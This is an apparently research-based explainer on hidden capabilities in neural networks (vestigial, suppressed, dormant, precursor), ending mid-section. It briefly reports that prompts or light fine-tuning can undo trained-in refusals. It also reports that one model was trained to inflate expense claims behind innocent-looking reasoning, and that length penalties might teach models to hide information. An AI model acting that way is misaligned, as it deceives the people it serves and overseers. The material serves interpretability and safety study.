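# Vestigial, suppressed, dormant and precursor capabilities in neural networks

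## What it means for a network to have a capability it does not show

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit some target. Developers don't write the resulting abilities by hand or get a list of them after training, so they learn what a network can do mostly by setting it tasks and counting the right answers. A low count may mean that the network lacks the ability, or that it has some or all of it but does not show it. Researchers describe abilities that don't show as "vestigial", "suppressed", "dormant" or "precursor", though they often use these words loosely. The distinctions matter most for dangerous abilities, because one that any user can bring out with a better-worded request is a more immediate risk than one that would take months of further training.

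Suppose a tester gives four language models the same questions in three-digit multiplication, such as 347 × 682, and all four score 2%.

- The calculator network learned long multiplication early in its training. Later its developers gave it a calculator program to call, and from then on training rewarded the calls. The components that once did the multiplying are still there, but the rest of the network no longer uses their result, and the test provides no calculator.
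- The refusal network also learned to multiply. A company then made it into a homework tutor by training it to withhold final answers. Inside, it still computes 236,654; what comes out is a polite suggestion to have another go.
- The quick-answer network can multiply if it first writes out the partial products (208,200, then 27,760, then 694). Its habit is to give a number at once, and the number is a guess.
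- The half-taught network has the times tables, and it can add columns and carry. It has never learned to combine these for two long numbers.

The four networks score the same because they all get the easy questions right, in which at least one factor is a round hundred. These make up just under 2% of all pairs of three-digit numbers.

### Stages of training and tools for looking inside

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they gradually adjust the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers save checkpoints, which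 are copies of the network at particular points in training. A researcher could compare checkpoints from before and after the tutor training to see how that training changed the refusal network.

Other tools work on the activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input. A probe is a small separate predictor that researchers train to read some property from those numbers. If a probe recovered the product from the refusal network, it would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ablation can provide evidence of use. The researcher disables a component and looks at what changes. In patching, the researcher replaces a component's activations or weights with those from another run or another checkpoint, to see whether the behaviour transfers with them. Researchers use all these tools to look for a mechanism, or circuit, meaning the set of components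 that together carry out a computation.

Another tool, pass@k, needs no access to the model's internals. It measures the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and it can distinguish between models with the same average score. A model with an independent 2% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would have a pass@50 of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A model that always answered the easiest 2% of questions correctly and always failed the rest would score 2% for any k.

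### When a model "can" do something

Philosophers have argued over the meaning of "can" for more than a century. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply that work to machine learning and reach their definition by correcting problems in simpler ones.

The crudest test of a capability is to ask the model one question and check whether the answer is right. Harding and Sharadin challenge this test with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer, yet almost no interesting claim about its abilities is true. A test should therefore require reliable success over a range of questions. (Pass@k with a very large k has the same problem, since random guessing eventually produces the right answer.) Under a better definition, a model has an ability if it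 reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think this is what most practitioners mean, and it rightly allows for a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another.

This criterion still counts coincidental successes. If a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. Real tests have the same fault, since a model may have memorised the questions from its training data. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, but it relied largely on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer.

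They fix this by adding a conditional. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. In short, the model would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks here because they take no position on whether language models have intentions.

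A network counts as trying a task if its output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, such as 24 in place of 23, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter, such as "the sum of" in place of a plus sign. The answer doesn't have to be right. The half-taught network is trying and failing, because its wrong answer changes when 347 is replaced with 348 but stays the same when the question is reworded. The refusal network produces much the same refusal for any pair of long numbers, so by this test it is not trying.

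This kind of evaluation runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and scores the rest. Harding and Sharadin warn against strong conclusions where the attempts cover only a narrow range of questions. For example, under ordinary prompts the refusal network attempts only multiplications of round hundreds. It gets them all right, but this is very little evidence that it can compute 347 × 682.

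The definition must also separate the model from its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model. This function takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each token that might come next. The program that cuts text into tokens, the method of sampling from the scores, the wording of the prompt and any filter on the output are all background conditions. They admit that this division is largely a convention, and say that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model.

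By this definition, the quick-answer network can multiply, because asking it to show its working changes only the background. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly it makes a new model. Harding and Sharadin nonetheless accept that if a skill appears after very little fine-tuning compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. The calculator network is a harder case. If no prompt gets the old components back into use, the network lacks the capability to multiply, even though its weights still contain most of the mechanism it would need.

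Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that a purely behavioural test has limits. It cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly every change to the input matters, which leaves nothing to hold constant. They expect that some cases will require examining the model's internal computation.

A stricter definition of capability makes no reference to trying. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and infers nothing about its hidden workings. Anyone can check the result, but under this definition the quick-answer network gains and loses the ability to multiply when the tester switches protocols, even though the network itself has not changed. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know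 what stays the same about the network across protocols, so the conditional definition is more useful, provided the conditions are recorded.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, reach a similar place from cognitive science, where performance (what a system does on a test) has long been separate from competence (what it has the computational capacity to do under ideal conditions). They list three ways in which a competent model can fail:

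- The test may demand something extra. Models often do worse when a prompt asks which of two sentences is grammatical than when the researcher simply compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences.
- The model may have too little room to compute. In one experiment, networks solved a task about triples of numbers perfectly when they could first output a string of meaningless dots, and did no better than baseline when they had to answer at once.
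- Another process may interfere. A small network can contain a working general method for modular addition (addition on a clock face) while memorised answers still spoil its results.

In a revised version, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call the mistake of ignoring such factors "auxiliary oversight."

### How able, and how likely

If lucky hits are rare enough to ignore, a score is the product of two quantities:

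P(correct) = P(tries) × P(correct, given that it tries)

Both networks answer 2% of the questions correctly, but the refusal network attempts only those questions, while the half-taught network attempts all of them and gets the rest wrong. Capability is a network's accuracy on the questions it attempts, measured under the best conditions the tester can find. How often it attempts them is a matter of propensity, which is how likely a model is to use a capability it has.

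Harding and Sharadin use this split to explain what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, where the scores come from a second model that developers have trained on people's preferences. After RLHF, a model produces hate speech far less often. On their account, it tries less often but would succeed about as well as before if it did try. Their reasons are that RLHF makes few changes to the weights compared with earlier training, that it penalises large departures from the original model, that a little further fine-tuning undoes it, and that suitable prompts get round it. These facts concern RLHF as developers practised it up to about 2023, so they do not establish that heavier training would leave the skill just as intact.

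Prompts can also affect either factor. Putting a few worked examples at the top of a prompt mainly gets the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step mainly raises its chance of succeeding at the attempt. Often a plain request is enough. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports 90 trials in which three models produced a "non-causal" type of solution 80 to 87% of the time when explicitly asked. The paper presents these trials as an exploratory check that the content was there, not as a measure of how often it would appear.

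"Propensity" can also mean any systematic tendency, such as a bias or an appetite for risk. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the contrast between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance changes with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model, but a propensity can lower it by being too strong or too weak. They therefore multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product to peak at 1. Success is likely only when θ, which now represents the propensity, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

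Suppose a model prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads it to the wrong pot, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. As u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability. In tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

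Neither factor shows how much of a skill a failing model already has. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, approaches this by comparing a model's "natural" performance on a task with its performance when the tester supplies correct answers to the preliminary steps, and when the tester supplies false ones. If the half-taught network were given the correct partial products for 347 × 682, it would only need to add them up, which it can do.

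### Aristotle's grammarian and the glass in its packing

Aristotle distinguished lacking a skill from not using it. In *On the Soul*, he observes that people call someone "a knower" in three senses. Any human being is a knower because humans are a kind that can learn. A person who has learned grammar is a knower even when thinking of something else. A person who is recognising a letter A at this moment knows in the fullest sense. The first two are only potential knowers. To reach actual knowledge, the first has to change repeatedly under instruction, while the second can start at will unless an "external counteracting cause" prevents it. Aristotle says that this second step, from having knowledge to using it, should not be called teaching. According to *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, his early work separated only having knowledge from using it, and *On the Soul* added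 the potential to acquire it.

Like the grammarian, the quick-answer network already has the capability. Getting it to multiply is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an existing capability by prompting, sampling many answers, steering its activations or light training. The half-taught network still has to learn. Aristotle's category of the learner is wide enough to include a network with random weights, which could also learn to multiply, but the half-taught network is further along because it has some of the parts.

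Philosophers now discuss the "counteracting cause" in a large literature on dispositions, which are properties like fragility that an object can have without ever displaying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reviews counterexamples to a natural first definition, that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A fragile glass in packing material would not break, because the packing, called a mask, blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breakage. A "fink" adds or removes the disposition itself at the moment of the test, like a device that cuts the current in a live wire whenever something touches it. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition, as when a sturdy dish breaks only because someone who hates the sound it makes when struck tears it apart.

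Masks also differ from lasting changes to the object. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives the example of glassblowers, who anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, whereas packing would leave its fragility unchanged. In a network, the extreme case of a lasting change is erasure, where the network has lost a capability and needs as much learning to regain it as a model that never had it would need to acquire it.

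Harding and Sharadin apply the idea of a mask to a filter that stops every harmful output before a user sees it. The model keeps its general ability, and only the combination of model and filter lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes the same distinction using a trained tennis player without a racquet, who has the general ability to serve but cannot serve here and now.

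A filter sits outside the network, like packing round a glass. The tutor training changed the refusal network's weights, so the mask, if it is one, is part of the network itself. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal to an object in this way. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but a layer of oxide forms on it and protects it. Sungho Choi objects that if masks could be internal, aluminium would have a disposition to rust that its own oxide layer masks, which sounds absurd. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, replies that a disposition is not fully specified until its circumstances are stated. One object can have two opposed dispositions if they concern different circumstances, or if neither shows itself every time. The absurdity arises only when both are supposed to operate nearly always in the same circumstances.

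That answer works well for the refusal network if the network withholds the product from pupils but gives it to a teacher who is marking homework, because it then has both dispositions. The hard case is a refusal that no prompt can get past. Harding and Sharadin concede that this is a problem for their definition, since "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true even though most people would say that training had removed the ability. Conditional accounts of human ability have long faced the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Keith Lehrer's example of a person with a pathological horror of red sweets, who would take one if they chose to but cannot choose to. One proposed remedy requires that some action leading to success be "practically available" to the agent, but the Encyclopedia objects that this phrase is itself about ability. For a language model, Harding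 and Sharadin suggest reading it as the probability that the model produces a suitable output. On that reading, a refusal that no prompt can get past does remove the capability, even if the multiplying mechanism still works.

### Four words and the questions they answer

| Term | Question | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Vestigial | Where did it come from? | It arose while training rewarded it, and it is still there although it no longer serves that function. |
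| Suppressed | What stops it showing? | It still works inside the network, but something that later training added keeps it from the output. |
| Dormant | Does it work now? | It is intact and nothing inhibits it, but neither the inputs nor the model's usual way of responding call on it. |
| Precursor | What could it become? | It is a component of, or a step towards, a capability that the model does not yet have. |

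Each label depends on a different question, so one capability can have two of them. The refusal network's multiplication is suppressed, and it is also vestigial because training once rewarded it for producing answers and it no longer produces them. If an unusual prompt reactivated the calculator network's old components, its multiplication would be both dormant and vestigial. If those components were now used for something else, such as checking whether the calculator's result is about the right size, they would be co-opted, meaning built for one function and now serving another.

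A capability cannot be both suppressed and dormant in the same circumstances, because a dormant capability is by definition free of inhibition. Nor can a model have a dormant capability and also merely a precursor of that same capability. But a complete capability can be a precursor of a different one. For example, the half-taught network's column addition is complete as addition and a precursor of long multiplication. The labels therefore mean little unless they refer to a specific capability.

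"Vestigial" differs somewhat from the other terms because it is a claim about history. Two networks with identical weights give the same results on every behavioral test, probe and ablation. Their ability to multiply could still be vestigial in one and not in the other if they reached those weights through different training, and only checkpoints or a training record would show this.

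## Vestigial capabilities: left over from earlier training

A vestigial organ is one that has lost the function it evolved for. It need not be useless. The human tailbone is what remains of a tail, and muscles of the pelvic floor still attach to it. For a mechanism in a neural network, the idea comes down to three conditions:

1. The mechanism once helped. At some point in training it improved the network's results.
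2. It no longer serves that function, usually because a better mechanism has taken over.
3. It persists because nothing in training removes it.

A mechanism that fails the first condition is a by-product of training, and one that fails the second is still in use. The third condition separates vestigial mechanisms from co-opted ones. Training preserves a co-opted mechanism because it has acquired a new function that training rewards, while a vestigial mechanism survives only because no pressure acts against it.

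Naomi Saphra drew the comparison with evolution in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. Saphra objects that researchers often examine only the finished network and explain each feature by its apparent purpose. Europeans once explained cuckoo eggs in other birds' nests this way, as a chance for the host bird to show hospitality. A feature that looks important in a finished network may be vestigial, like the tailbone, or a side effect that never did anything, like much of our DNA. Saphra expects some vestigial features because networks behave very differently early and late in training. Language models, for example, begin by predicting each word from the few words before it, and pick up grammar later. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints.

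The essay gave no example of a vestigial mechanism. In the same year Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineers networks, raised the idea on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He suggested that some parts of a network might make sense only as "weird vestigial organs" that a later algorithm had replaced. He knew of no concrete example but said he would be very surprised if it didn't happen.

### A leftover rule about brackets

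The best candidate so far comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which Saphra co-authored. The researchers trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to classify strings of brackets as "yes" or "no". Every "yes" string in the training data was properly nested, like (()()), and every "no" string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could classify all the training strings correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as ))((, where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

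Most of the single-layer networks counted. But on the unfamiliar strings, 18 of them output "yes" if the first bracket was an opening one and "no" if it was a closing one. This rule would be right about 75% of the time on the training data, since it correctly classifies all the "yes" strings and half of the "no" strings. It would have helped early in training, but it can't explain the networks' final accuracy of at least 99% on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survives in a "vestigial circuit", which they define as one that the network needed early in training but not at the end.

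They have two pieces of evidence. The first involves weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that weights which contribute little to the network's performance shrink away. The 18 networks that followed the first-bracket rule were all among the 30 single-layer ones trained without weight decay, and none of the 60 trained with it followed the rule. The second is that single-layer networks which end up counting often pass through a stage where they score about 55% on the unfamiliar strings, as the first-bracket rule would. Where the researchers had saved a checkpoint, they could confirm the rule string by string, but between checkpoints they had to infer it from the score.

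But nobody has located the circuit. Li and colleagues suppose that the network learned to suppress it on familiar strings, but a simpler arrangement would produce the same answers. The network could output yes only if the numbers match and the string starts with an opening bracket. This would be right on every familiar string. On the unfamiliar strings the numbers always match, so only the first bracket would affect the answer. The old rule would then be redundant on familiar strings rather than suppressed, though it would be a leftover either way.

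The same paper describes attention heads that look vestigial but probably aren't. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the input to another, and some of the deeper networks had heads that seemed to track nesting. Yet these networks followed the nesting rule better on unfamiliar strings when the researchers flattened their attention patterns. The heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay, where leftovers would be expected to be less common. The researchers conjecture that the heads are side effects of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar input.

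Evidence from language models is thinner. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks attention heads that help models handle ambiguous words. In a model with 14 million weights, ablating one head hurt performance early in pretraining, while ablating its neighbour hurt performance later on. The first head could be a leftover, but it might also have taken on another function or become a backup for the second, in which case ablating it alone would have little effect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that fewer neurons account for most of the effect on a grammatical task as training proceeds, and that each later set is largely a subset of the one before. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that some heads that perform a copying function early in training later drop out. The neurons and heads that drop out in these two studies are candidates for vestigial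 mechanisms, but training may instead have erased them or put them to another use.

### Grokking: a leftover that training removes

Some networks get every training question right but do badly on new questions for a long time, then abruptly get better at them. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that groks. It learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock face with 113 hours, from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

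The finished network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles using trigonometric identities. For every possible answer c to the sum of a and b, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113,

which is largest when c is the correct answer. It does this for five values of k, the "key frequencies", and adds the results. The waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

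Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on it at each stage. "Excluded loss" is the network's error on the training questions after the researchers delete the five frequencies from its output, so it shows how well the network does from memory. "Restricted loss" is the error when they keep almost nothing except those frequencies, so it shows how well the general method does alone. The two measures divide the training into three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

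- In memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, the network learns the training answers by heart. Excluded loss falls together with ordinary training loss, so the five frequencies are playing no part.
- In circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises although the network still gets the training questions right. It is moving from memory to the general method. Its results on new questions stay poor, even though the circuit that will answer them is already forming.
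- In clean-up, from 9,400 to about 14,000, weight decay removes the memorised answers. The total size of the weights drops sharply, and accuracy on new questions rises to nearly 100%.

The memorised answers meet the first condition, since at first they were all the network had. By the end of circuit formation they also meet the second, because the general method can answer the same questions and their main remaining effect is to make the answers to new questions worse. They fail the third, since weight decay removes them in favour of the general method, which gets the same results with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues more generally that training with weight decay favours whichever circuit produces a given output with smaller weights, and that with enough data this is the circuit that generalises.

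Switching off weight decay did not produce vestigial memorisation in these experiments, because without weight decay or some similar pressure the networks never grokked, so nothing replaced the memorised answers. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* notes that it is slower and often much harder to produce. Networks that grok this way would be a good place to look for vestigial memorisation. In the bracket networks, the newer rule formed without weight decay and the old one seems to have stayed.

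Nanda's network may contain one other leftover. Six frequencies stand out in the part that first encodes the numbers, but the later parts make significant use of only five. The sixth might be the remains of an abandoned attempt or equally a by-product, since the paper doesn't show that it ever improved the network's answers.

The parts that training prunes late are not always leftovers. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that computes shortest paths through a graph. The network worked on new graphs after about 1,000 epochs, but the ten connections in its final circuit did not work by themselves until about epoch 3,000. In between, a larger circuit computed the paths while a penalty on the weights gradually trimmed it. The paper contrasts this with the vestigial circuits of the bracket study, because the trimmed parts had been necessary to the working mechanism.

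### In-context learning: old parts with a new function

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that it appeared during training and then went away. Each prompt showed the networks eight labelled handwritten characters and a ninth that they had to label. Some of the eight always belonged to the same class as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the prompt. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels instead. Copying emerged first and then slowly faded, while the training loss kept falling.

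The fading alone doesn't show what became of the copying mechanism. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller version with two layers of eight attention heads, 12,800 classes of character, and only two labelled characters in each prompt. They used four tests, or evaluators, to tell the possible strategies apart. Suppose that in training character A always has label 24 and character B always has label 25. The network now has to label an A:

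| Evaluator | Labelled characters in the prompt | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | A = 0, B = 1 | Only copying from the prompt gives 0. |
| In-weights learning | Two other characters with their usual labels | Only memory gives 24. |
| Context-constrained in-weights learning | C = 24, D = 31 | Memory gives 24, and the network can see that label in the prompt. |
| Flip | A = 25, B = 24 | Copying gives 25 and memory gives 24. |

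A hybrid strategy, rather than pure memory, had replaced copying, since the network barely beat chance on the second test. In the hybrid, the network has memorized which label belongs to A but needs that label to appear somewhere in the prompt. Copying and the hybrid coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. On the flip test, the network's answers shifted steadily from copying to the hybrid, until they reflected only the hybrid.

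Both strategies use two steps. In copying, first-layer heads look at the previous item and so attach each character to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then find the label whose attached character matches the query and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid, the first-layer heads look at the label itself. The authors think these heads now supply a typical picture of the character the label stood for in training, but could not verify this directly. The second-layer heads still find a matching label and copy it.

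Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping weights between checkpoints. They first replaced each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training. Except at the very beginning, the patched networks behaved much like the originals, including the rise and fall of copying. When they instead kept the first layer from a chosen checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the behaviour hardly changed after that checkpoint. The switch from copying to the hybrid therefore takes place in the first layer, and both use the second layer.

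The second-layer heads are co-opted. They formed as part of the copying strategy, and training now keeps them because the hybrid depends on them. The first-layer heads have switched roles, which overwrote their old function, so the earlier ability has disappeared without leaving anything vestigial behind.

The researchers call the relation between the strategies "coopetition", because the two compete for the first layer and cooperate through the second. Networks trained from scratch on data that only copying could solve got stuck for a long time. When the researchers gave such a network the trained second layer from the ordinary run and froze it, the network learned to copy quickly.

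They also put the idea into a small mathematical model, in which training minimises

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

Here a is the first-layer part that copying needs, d is the part the hybrid needs, and b and c are the shared second-layer parts. The asterisks mark the values at which each part works perfectly, and ⊗ multiplies the parts together, so a strategy works only if all its parts do. A positive μ means perfect copying still leaves some error, and α sets how strongly a and d compete. In simulations, a grows faster than d and nearly reaches its target, then falls back to zero as d catches up.

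The formula also shows how a could be left vestigial. Once the hybrid is perfect, the factor after the multiplication sign is zero, so only the competition term still acts on a, pushing it to zero. If α were zero, nothing would act on a, and it would stay at whatever value it had reached, with no further effect on the loss.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) describes a similar change of role in a two-layer language model. After 8,500 training steps, several attention heads help predict common short combinations of words. By the end of training, the same heads do other things, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the word that followed it.

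Weight decay penalises large weights regardless of when they were learned, so it doesn't always work against the older strategy. In grokking it removes the earlier solution, but Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that L2 regularisation, a closely related penalty, seemed to make copying last.

The order of the strategies can vary too. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares the fading of in-context learning to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that an organism first develops in response to its environment becomes fixed in its genes. In-context learning came before memory when networks classified characters, but after it when they predicted points on a wave. The paper attributes the difference to which strategy is easier to learn at the start. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*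 (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general solution gave way to one specialised to the training tasks, and explains this by a trade-off in which accuracy comes to outweigh simplicity as training goes on. Both papers help explain why one strategy replaces another, but they don't establish what remains of the replaced strategy, because they track the network's behaviour and overall complexity.

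### Reasoning that the answer may no longer need

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An online post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that much of this text is left over from earlier in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever text came before a high-scoring answer. Some of the text may help at first, but the model may later learn to find the answer directly, in a single pass through its layers. Training then puts no particular pressure on the model to drop the text.

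The post tests this on a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Arditi measured how often the model's recommendation fitted the rule:

- With its usual written reasoning, the model scored 99.5%.
- When Arditi forced it to answer at once, under the original prompt that still asked for reasoning, it scored 73.6%.
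- When he forced it to answer at once and changed the prompt to ask only for a recommendation, it scored 81.3%.

The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, since the model can do the work without it "most of the time". It attributes the drop to the model never having had to answer without reasoning first. The two forced conditions give this some support. The model wrote no reasoning in either, but changing the prompt recovered nearly 8 points, so lost reasoning can't explain the whole drop.

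But that leaves 18 points. If approvals and rejections were about equally common, guessing would score 50%, and without its reasoning the model would keep only between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing. The reasoning may well have helped the model answer correctly. Giving the model a little practice at answering directly would help test this, as would keeping the usual format and replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text. One commenter describes an experiment closer to the second test, in which a model learned to inflate expense claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning. The model still inflated claims when the commenter scrambled or deleted the reasoning. The comment gives no figures, but this looks like a clearer case of text that the answer doesn't depend on.

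Another commenter objected that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalised length, rewarded only the outcome and used the same kind of input as the test. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but advised against one because it might teach models to hide information in fewer words. The author also thought the useless text could have some value, like fossils, as a record of how the model used to reason. The exchange fits the third condition well, because a length penalty would act on surplus text as weight decay acts on surplus weights, and the text survives without one.

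The first condition causes more trouble. According to the post, training reinforces text that *correlates* with reward, whether or not it helped to produce the right answer. Text that never helped is a by-product, not a vestige. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) gives the example of a chess model whose intermediate "thoughts" are internal numbers instead of words. Replacing them with random noise barely changed how often the model played legal moves, both before and after reinforcement learning, so the paper concludes that the model had never relied on their content.

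To tell the two apart, one has to measure how much a model uses its reasoning both before and after training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this on 40 tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They cut off the reasoning after each token k in turn, forced an answer, and compared its probability p_k with the probability p_T after the full reasoning of T tokens. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning, is the average difference:

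CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T,

where JS is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If it is near zero, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

During reinforcement learning, the measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. The tasks where it fell are the better candidates for vestigial reasoning, because the model came to depend less on text that had previously made some difference. The measure rarely rose on tasks where it started low, and the reasoning there looks more like a by-product. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer these tasks without reasoning, which worked about as well or better on tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant. The reasoning became more important on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

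Reasoning can be vestigial for some questions and not others. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examined a model after reinforcement learning on questions it had already met in earlier training. For about half of them, the model retrieved a memorised answer and then wrote reasoning to match, while it still worked out the answers to the rest. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* predicts something similar within a single long problem, where a model might do five steps at a time internally and still write out all twenty.

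### Leftover parts and leftover abilities

A network that keeps part of an old mechanism but cannot do the old task has a vestigial structure but not a vestigial capability. The bracket networks appear to have both, since they consistently apply the first-bracket rule to the right kind of string. The unused sixth frequency in the addition network is at most a vestigial structure.

A part that looks intact may no longer be fit for a given task. Singh and colleagues also trained a network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. They took its second layer at various points in training, froze it inside new networks, and tried to teach those networks to copy. This worked with layers taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million training sequences, but not with earlier or later ones. Singh and colleagues think the later layers had become too specialised. The original network had never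 learned to copy, so its second layer was not a remnant of copying. But a remnant faces the same risk, because later training keeps adjusting its weights for other purposes without preserving their fitness for the old one.

The calculator network could therefore be in either state. Finding its old multiplying components would show that it has a vestigial structure. It would have a vestigial capability only if some prompt could still make those components multiply correctly.

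## Suppressed capabilities: held back by later training

To call a capability suppressed is to make two claims:

1. The mechanism still works. On the inputs in question, the network still computes what the capability needs.
2. An identifiable later change keeps the result from the output. Undoing that change restores the capability without teaching the network the task.

The second claim is harder to establish. Researchers who retrain a network on a million multiplication problems until it multiplies again may simply have taught it the skill. If the network instead multiplies as soon as they delete one component, it almost certainly had the skill already.

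A refusal establishes neither claim. It shows that the model's propensity has changed, but the same polite suggestion to have another go could come from networks that differ inside:

- In suppression, the multiplying components run and produce 236,654, and a later component keeps the product from the output.
- In bypass, an early component recognises a pupil's question and changes the activations so that the multiplying components never start. They are intact, but there is no product inside the network to find.
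- In erasure, the tutor training has overwritten the multiplying components, and the network would have to learn multiplication again.

A bypassed mechanism is idle, like a dormant one, but only because later training has added something that keeps it from starting.

### A silenced feature in a small autoencoder

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs takes a list x of 16 numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is absent (zero) nine times out of ten, and otherwise has a size between 0.2 and 1. The network has two steps:

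h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E compresses the 16 numbers into four, called h. The decoder U and the biases b expand h into 16 outputs, and ReLU replaces any negative output with zero.

Sixteen features have to share four numbers. The researchers made two of them, A and B, share a single axis, so that B pushes h in one direction and A pushes it in exactly the opposite one. The output for B depends on a score z, which is what the network has computed just before the ReLU. If B is the only feature present and has size m,

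z = qm + b_B,

where q is how strongly B raises its own score and b_B is the bias for that output. If only A is present, the score is −qm + b_B.

The researchers kept the encoder frozen from the start. Once the rest of the network had learned to reconstruct the inputs, they trained it further to keep B's output small. They did this by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error:

L = (1/16) Σ (x̂_i − x_i)² + x̂_B², averaged over many inputs.

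They trained 100 networks with this geometry, and B's output fell almost to zero. But q stayed positive in all 100, so B still raised its own score. The bias kept that score below zero, and the ReLU turned the negative score into zero.

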